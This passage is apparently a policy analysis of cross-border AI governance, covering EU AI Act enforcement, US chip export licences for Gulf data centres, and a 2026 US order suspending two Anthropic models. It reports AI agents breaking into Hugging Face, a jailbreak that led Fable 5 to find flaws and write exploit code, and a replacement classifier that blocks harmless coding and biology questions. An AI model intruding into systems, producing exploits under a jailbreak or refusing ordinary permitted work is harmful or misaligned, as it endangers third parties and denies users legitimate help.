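For six months, each state's own decision applies within its territory. This fallback rule is sensible when the harm stays where people use the product. A biased recruitment tool on sale in Ireland, for example, mostly affects applicants there. The rule would protect Austria poorly if a product on sale in Ireland helped criminals attack computers abroad.

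The dispute takes almost seven months from Austria's order, and longer if the evaluation before it was slow. After the Commission decides, states must restrict the system "without undue delay", but they have no fixed deadline. Article 81 specifies no consequence for a missed deadline, so Austria's ban would presumably continue while Ireland kept its market open. Either government could challenge the Commission's decision at the Court of Justice, but under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the decision.

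The Act sets shorter deadlines for disputes over practices it prohibits outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. States have 30 days to object, and the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification.

The recruitment example is set in 2028 because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems such as recruitment software to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Before December 2027, regulators can act against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, but they can't ban a recruitment tool for failing the high-risk requirements. Once those requirements apply, a company may claim that its product isn't high-risk. Under Article 80, a regulator can reject that claim, and if the company still fails to comply, the same procedure for bans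 and objections follows.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with every rule but that a regulator still considers too dangerous. This situation comes closest to a plain disagreement about acceptable risk. The regulator can require the company to remove the danger by a date the regulator chooses, and the company must do so for every copy on the EU market. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified, again with no deadline. On paper, the cautious state's standard therefore applies across the EU while the Commission deliberates. Unlike Article 81, Article 82 does not say that all other states must enforce the result.

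### Products reserved for the AI Office

Many of the best-known AI products no longer fall under these national procedures. The omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive authority over systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This includes ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office also has exclusive authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

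A national regulator that suspects a breach in one of the reserved systems can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office must reply within four months, and it can decline if it gives reasons. Austria could therefore ban a start-up's recruitment software after 15 working days but might wait four months for the AI Office to decline to act against a similar product from OpenAI. Before the AI Office restricts a system, it must inform the regulator of each market concerned but does not need that regulator's consent.

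States can still use other laws to restrict AI systems. The AI Act leaves EU privacy rules in place, for example, and Italy's data protection authority used those rules to restrict ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

### The route for general-purpose models

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on the models themselves. National regulators can ask it to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can complain. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can issue a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. These alerts are the Act's main channel for escalating a safety alarm about a frontier model, but Article 90 doesn't oblige the Commission to act on them and sets no deadline.

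Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The text does not attach that condition to a recall, so the Commission could arguably order one sooner in an emergency. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. Developers that ignore a measure, withhold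 information or refuse access face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Member states have no vote at any stage. A government therefore has less say over a frontier model than over a recruitment tool, even though the model could do far more damage. Giving the decision to a single body prevents any one of 27 regulators from blocking a harmless model by mistake. But if the Commission wrongly considers a model safe, a government that disagrees can take no measure of its own under the Act, and the model stays on sale in every member state.

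### Enforcement since August 2026

These powers, including the power to fine, took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office faced criticism almost immediately, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A trade association for small technology companies complained that Europe had stayed silent about the intrusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A Commission official told the outlet that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

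The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others, and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

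The document's title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but Article 91 obliges developers to answer requests about general-purpose models.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine leading models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without these environments, it would have to rely heavily on developers' own tests to decide whether a recall was justified.

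Staffing may limit how often it can do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Act also gives developers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less leverage over older models for now.

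### What national security leaves to each state

Article 2(3) does not affect member states' powers over national security, whoever does the work for them. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the exemption can also cover a private contractor working for an army. Other states can't use Article 81 to object to such a system, and the Commission can't recall it. Each state therefore has a right to proceed alone in this area, subject to any limits on the machine it uses.

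The military exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so if a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the civilian use. The exemption also refers to AI systems rather than models, so the Act's safety duties should still apply to a general-purpose model sold in the EU, even if defence ministries are among the customers. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that a ministry trains for its own secret use and never puts on the market. The Commission could therefore withdraw a model from civilian users while an army in the same country continued to run its own version.

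The Act contains no special procedure for deciding whether a use is exclusively military. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But another government would have to find out about the use before challenging such a claim, and the Act does not require a state to disclose a military system to its partners.

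## Conditions on American chips in Gulf data centres

The Gulf deals are among the largest attempts to share AI computing across borders. The partners have no joint vote, and American power over the data centres comes mainly from export law, which the US government can change on its own.

### How the licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants export licences for AI chips. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the chip, the country, the recipient and the intended use. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 a licence was needed for shipments to about 40 countries, and for shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The rules still apply after delivery, so an owner in Abu Dhabi who wants to resell a chip may need American permission again, even if the buyer is in the same city.

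Commerce leads the review of an ordinary export licence application, and State, Defense and Energy can recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee, and can then go to a cabinet-level board and finally the president. The departments are supposed to settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days. This is a proper escalation procedure, but only American agencies can use it, so the host state can only lobby.

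BIS does not normally publish individual licences, but a January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, indicates the terms it can impose. Buyers must screen their customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. A maker's sales of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half its sales of that product to American customers for use in the United States. The chips in each shipment must also be tested before they leave the United States, but the rule does not require testing of any model.

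To check compliance, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to keep records and has an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates who works with local authorities. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. No chips ship while an application is pending, so delay at that stage favours the United States. Suspending a licence stops further deliveries but does not switch off chips that are already running, so delay then favours the host. The licence therefore gives the United States a strong veto over supplying chips to a data centre, but only a weak veto over any particular training run there.

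In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a general system. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could import. It also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the favoured first tier contained 18 countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the withdrawal also ended the control on weights and a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance.

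### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The Emirati government effectively controls G42, the UAE's leading AI company. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. American officials were worried about G42's past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, so the deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, though both governments contributed to the negotiations.

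The agreement's text is secret. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) pieces together the main terms from company statements and press reports. The companies must comply with American export law, raise their security standards and prevent diversion of the technology. G42 must check its customers' identities to keep Chinese entities out. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take disputes to arbitration in London rather than the Emirati courts.

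Microsoft's deal with G42 is the only one of the four Gulf deals Chavez examined that has a known dispute procedure. The procedure suits commercial disputes, because arbitrators can decide whether G42 broke a promise and what it owes. They could probably do little about a training run that Microsoft considers too dangerous but that breaks no promise. Neither company has said publicly how the committee resolves disagreements between its members, or whether it can suspend service in the meantime.

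In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. Microsoft runs the cloud software there, so it can cut off a user directly. The agreement seems to cover only these systems, not what G42 does on other equipment.

G42 went further than the agreement required by removing Huawei equipment and selling its holdings in various Chinese technology companies. These concessions suggest that the prospect of being refused a licence can be enough to change a partner's behaviour.

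### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a campus of AI data centres that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. It would draw 1 gigawatt and hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

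The announcement did not authorise any exports. Chavez reported in October 2025 that the campus still had no authorisation for its chips and that the governments had not settled the detailed security conditions. In the meantime, G42 could construct the buildings but not install the chips. In November, the Commerce Department said it had authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

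In April 2026 the two governments held the first meeting of a working group on the partnership, according to the Emirati newspaper The National. The group gives the UAE a place to raise complaints, but the Commerce Department still decides who gets chips.

In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into a group of countries that it generally reserves for close allies, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). A shipment is exempt from that requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

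| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
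| Other companies | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The UAE's armed forces can therefore import AI chips with less paperwork than a private hospital in Dubai.

G42 and Core42 are supposed to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define this phrase. The rule is also inconsistent. Its introduction suggests that a company must reapply only if it fails to become American, but a note in the legal text ends both approvals in any case unless BIS acts. If the note applies as written, BIS can end G42's privileged access by doing nothing.

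A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the secretary to consult the Defense or Energy departments and sets no consequence for missing the deadline. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) criticises the process as undefined.

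The approvals also depend on the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). This condition does not make models safer, though it may suit both governments.

### Security conditions and safety conditions

Nearly all the known conditions concern who gets the chips, the computing or the models. The table includes terms that Chavez expected to find in Gulf licences, although the licences are not public.

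| Condition | Danger it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free chips only for listed recipients and end users | Diversion | Published in July 2026 |
| Licence for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Access by third countries | Published in November 2026 |
| Identity checks on customers | Access by third countries | Partly published; the Microsoft–G42 terms are secret |
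| No Chinese technology or staff | Diversion and theft | Expected in licences |
| Logs, audits and American inspections | Undetected breaches | Expected in licences |
| A sealed-off area for chips and model weights | Theft of weights | Microsoft has considered it |
| Outside tests before training or release | Dangerous models | No published condition |
| A limit on a model's computing or capabilities | Dangerous models | No published condition |
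| A duty to pause after a serious incident | Dangerous models | No published condition |

The export rules on weapons come closest to a safety condition. Even a listed recipient needs a licence for certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 BIS also warned foreign companies against training models for Chinese firms if the models could support such weapons or military intelligence. A company that ignored the warning could be added to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. But these rules depend on the customer and the purpose. They would be poorly suited to a case in which G42 trained a model for ordinary research and then discovered that it could help someone make a pathogen.

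The deals' secret terms could include safety tests, though nothing in the accounts so far suggests that they do. Keeping site security plans secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help thieves. A rule requiring a safety test above a certain number of FLOP seems to have less need for secrecy, and other countries could not rely on it if it were secret.

### Control over chips already installed

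American controls long dealt mainly with physical shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent computing abroad. The rule of 19 November 2026 covers such rentals directly. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

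The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At a realistic training speed, that many chips would take just over a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The United States has a computing threshold for foreign data centres, but the customer's nationality triggers it. A Chinese company that wanted to rent 1,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for a weather model would trigger it, while a British company could rent 100,000 there without doing so.

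The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later begins selling that much computing to restricted customers, its owner or operator must get authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS cannot switch off machines in another country, so it threatens to withhold later shipments. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", in the wording quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

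The threat of losing access to new chips should worry a host that wants to stay near the frontier. If the world's total AI computing doubles every nine months, as chip sales have, a country cut off from new chips would see its share of that total fall to about 40 per cent of its former level after a year. The threat is much weaker as a safety measure, because the run that caused the dispute can still be finished on the existing chips.

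Stopping a run quickly requires action by whoever operates the machine. American companies were expected to receive about four-fifths of the chips going to the UAE, and the US government can give orders to those companies, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. It has less leverage over G42 and Humain when they run the machines themselves.

Chavez also describes a slower loss of control, which he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and appears to comply with the rules, so nobody reviews the whole site again. He adds that no American agency was responsible for monitoring how foreign data centres used the technology day to day. Officials would therefore tend to find out about a problem only when it was serious enough for them to consider revoking a licence.

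### What the host can refuse or demand

A host state can close a site, cut its power, bar a customer or refuse entry to American inspectors. A host that refused inspections might lose access to future chips, but it would keep the ones it had. Chavez warns that the host's legal authority over the buildings could eventually override American influence, whatever the partners intended.

Gulf states also have money to bargain with. BIS values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and Gulf funds help finance American AI companies. As these projects grow, suspending a licence would hurt more American firms, so the threat becomes less credible. Chavez worries that companies could also soften their positions on governance or human rights to keep Gulf funding and market access. So far, both sides have made visible concessions. G42 gave up Huawei equipment, and the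 UAE obtained chips for its own company and licence-free access for its armed forces.

Either Gulf state could add the missing safety condition itself, without American consent, by requiring an outside test before any large training run on its territory. But developers could then move to a host with weaker requirements, which is the usual argument for several hosts adopting a common threshold.

### A Canadian developer in Saudi Arabia

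Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. In 2025 Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud business, which will operate the cloud systems. In a separate deal, Nvidia agreed to supply chips for data centres that Humain will run itself, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Chavez found no public equivalent of the Microsoft–G42 agreement for either deal, and no framework between the US and Saudi governments as of October 2025. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI the next month. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's list of approved companies to become the template for other Gulf states.

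In July 2026 Humain agreed to provide at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The capacity should be running by late 2027 and can grow over the following five years. Fitzgerald, in *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration*, describes the deal as part of Canada's effort to rely less on the United States. As a rough estimate, 50 megawatts would power 35,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight days.

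If Humain uses the American chips it has ordered, several governments have some hold over Cohere's work, each at a different point.

| Government | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip exports | Refuse or suspend Humain's licences |
| Saudi Arabia | The site, the power and Humain | Stop the run or bar Cohere |
| Canada | Cohere as a Canadian company | Regulate its conduct |
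| EU, if Cohere sells the model there | Access to the European market | Require risk assessments and, if necessary, order a recall |

None of the first three has publicly attached a safety threshold to the deal. The clearest safety duties would come from the EU, which is not involved in the data centre. The November rule does not restrict Cohere, because Cohere is headquartered in Canada. The rule could apply if Cohere trained a model for a Chinese company, because it "looks through the direct customer", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

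If the United States considered one of Cohere's training runs too dangerous, it would have to threaten chip deliveries to Humain, the Saudi company over which the licence gives it leverage. Cohere's home country, Canada, would have no vote on the licence, and the Saudi government could let the run continue on the chips already installed. Cohere's right to compensation or replacement computing would depend on its contract with Humain. A deal meant to reduce reliance on the United States could leave Cohere needing both American permission and Saudi goodwill.

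### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. By mid-2026 it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but not Canada, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At a summit that June, 35 governments signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said there that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported.

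On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories define the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that AI supply chains depend on, call protecting them a shared endeavour, and resolve to set up working groups. The American text uses "super intelligence" for AI, following a White House order on terminology.

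The declaration contains no veto, voting rule, dispute procedure or safety threshold. In its accompanying release, the State Department promises "a common baseline", but the phrase does not appear in the declaration. The closest match is the pair of definitions, one of which mentions misuse of a technology, but only as a risk to the participants' economic and national security. The signatories agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each can set its own. The proposed working group on security and resilience, one of five, could discuss a common threshold, but the declaration gives it no power to adopt one.

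The declaration does little to restrain the United States. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed, BIS released the rule that requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. The same rule bars chip designers with headquarters in Israel, another signatory, from "authorised" status, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without a separate approval. The requirements took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January. The declaration gave neither country a right to be consulted first or a body to appeal to.

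The EU had not signed when Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* appeared, though the Italian press expected it to join within days. The EU had objected to the vague definitions and to possible effects on its freedom to regulate. Saudi Arabia was not among the original signatories either, so even this loose commitment does not cover the Cohere deal.

### Arguments over the deals

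Supporters argue that Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway. If American companies supply them, the United States can at least attach conditions, which it could not do if Chinese companies supplied them. Chavez broadly accepts this argument, provided that Washington replaces improvised deals with consistent rules and better monitoring. G42's break with Huawei also supports the argument. Helberg, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, said he wants American-led systems to become "the global default" and complained that rivals use dependency "as a leash", though Gulf governments that depend on American licences might make the same complaint about Washington.

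Some critics think the United States is giving away too much. Reports continued to warn that chips in the UAE could end up serving Chinese companies, and inspectors would struggle to track hundreds of thousands of new chips a year. Chavez also points out that the Gulf governments are not democracies and that American officials would see little of how these governments trained national models or used them for military purposes. Others object to American control itself. Key4biz warns that Europe could share the costs of the rivalry with China while Washington sets the priorities. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry opposes closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Bean acknowledges complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding and unfocused but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

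How much the United States can demand depends largely on how good the Chinese alternative is. If Gulf states could easily switch to Chinese chips, threatening to refuse a licence would have little effect, and strict conditions might drive them away. Otherwise, the United States could ask for more than it has, including safety tests. China's small share of the world's AI computing suggests that switching at the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus would be difficult for now. The lack of published safety conditions therefore looks more like an American choice than a sign that Gulf states would refuse them.

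## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models

The US government can order an American company to stop serving a model, even though it cannot switch off chips in Abu Dhabi. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

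The two products share one model. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that block most requests to find or exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few vetted organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic had released both three days earlier.

### What European bodies had been offered

The vetted organisations belong to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April with about 50 partners and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries on 2 June. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not name them, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the South Korean company SK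 Telecom.

ENISA had been promised access to Mythos but probably did not have it yet when the order came. Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA could have access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA official then confirmed that the agency had no active access, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported, and the two sides were still negotiating how to keep the model secure. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion. It is unclear whether NATO had started using Mythos 5.

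### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export control bureau, BIS, tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise need none. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The June letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

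Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

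Mayer Brown doubts that either power authorizes the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Russians alike.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so Americans lost access too. Amazon's cloud business, which also sells Anthropic's models, said it had been asked to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

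The State, Defense and Energy departments, which can contest an ordinary licence, also had no formal say in the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

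### Competing accounts of the reason

Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The two reports are compatible if Lutnick asserted the risk that the rule requires but offered no evidence for it.

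Anthropic gave a more specific explanation, saying that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities when prompted this way, and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Kessler would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and mentioned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body.

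A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain the order against Mythos 5, which already lacked many of the safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That worry would fit the military intelligence rule better, though it would not justify cutting off the British government.

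Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which makes the reversal three days later harder to explain. But the government also asked OpenAI to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to a small group of partners first, and OpenAI agreed. The government was apparently worried about powerful cyber models in general, though it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

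### Who lost access, and for how long

| Users | What they lost on 12 June | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users worldwide | Fable 5 | Access returned from 1 July |
| More than 100 US institutions on Commerce's list | Mythos 5, if they already had it | Commerce approved access on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5, if they already had it | Still waiting on 30 June |
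| ENISA | An offer of access | Testing began about three months after the offer |
| Users of Anthropic's older models | Nothing | Service continued |

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American institutions. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The US government therefore kept an informal veto over foreign access to Mythos 5 after the formal one ended.

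Both the American order and a months-long argument between Anthropic and the EU over the scope of access delayed ENISA, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. When ENISA got Mythos 5, it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body that had been among the first outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

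Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so foreign partners that already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it and lost only an upgrade.

### Why Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June also listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to important new models and to set aside computing power for their research.

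Diplomacy may also have helped. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and that Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

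Foreign users had no part in these talks, in which one company and one government in effect set a safety standard for users everywhere. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and Anthropic passes those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

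### What users and allied governments could claim

Anthropic's announcement of the Glasswing expansion mentions security requirements for partners, but no right to notice, consultation, appeal or continued service. Even a contractual right to continued service would have helped little, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users. A contract could have entitled them to refunds, help moving to another model, or warning of a threatened order. According to Spencer Fane, most AI contracts do not address this risk. They typically offer credits for short outages and may allow customers to leave after long ones, but an 18-day suspension by government order falls between the two.

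One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a judge to annul the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so this was one of the few arguments available. After Commerce lifted the order, the court may have had little left to decide.

Allied governments had no formal channel, and lobbying did not win them an exemption. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The European Commission held talks with the White House. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says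 Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The exemption that Commerce granted on 26 June covered American institutions and their foreign employees, but no allied government.

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the cut-off confirmed fears that Washington had a "kill switch" for foreign access to American AI. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the main European developer of frontier models. European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Trade policy could help against another export order if it produced a commitment from the US government, but a contract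 with Anthropic could not, because it would not bind the Commerce Department.

Before the order, Regnier said the Commission would use the AI Office's enforcement powers from August to obtain access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Those powers include requesting access to a model to evaluate it. If Commerce forbade that access, Anthropic would have to disobey either Commerce or the Commission. The Commission could fine Anthropic but could not make the US government issue a licence.

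### What changed afterwards

Most of the new arrangements are between developers and the US government. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this route. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its best products for 18 days will probably feel they have to take part.

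Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their proposal scores each one on four questions:

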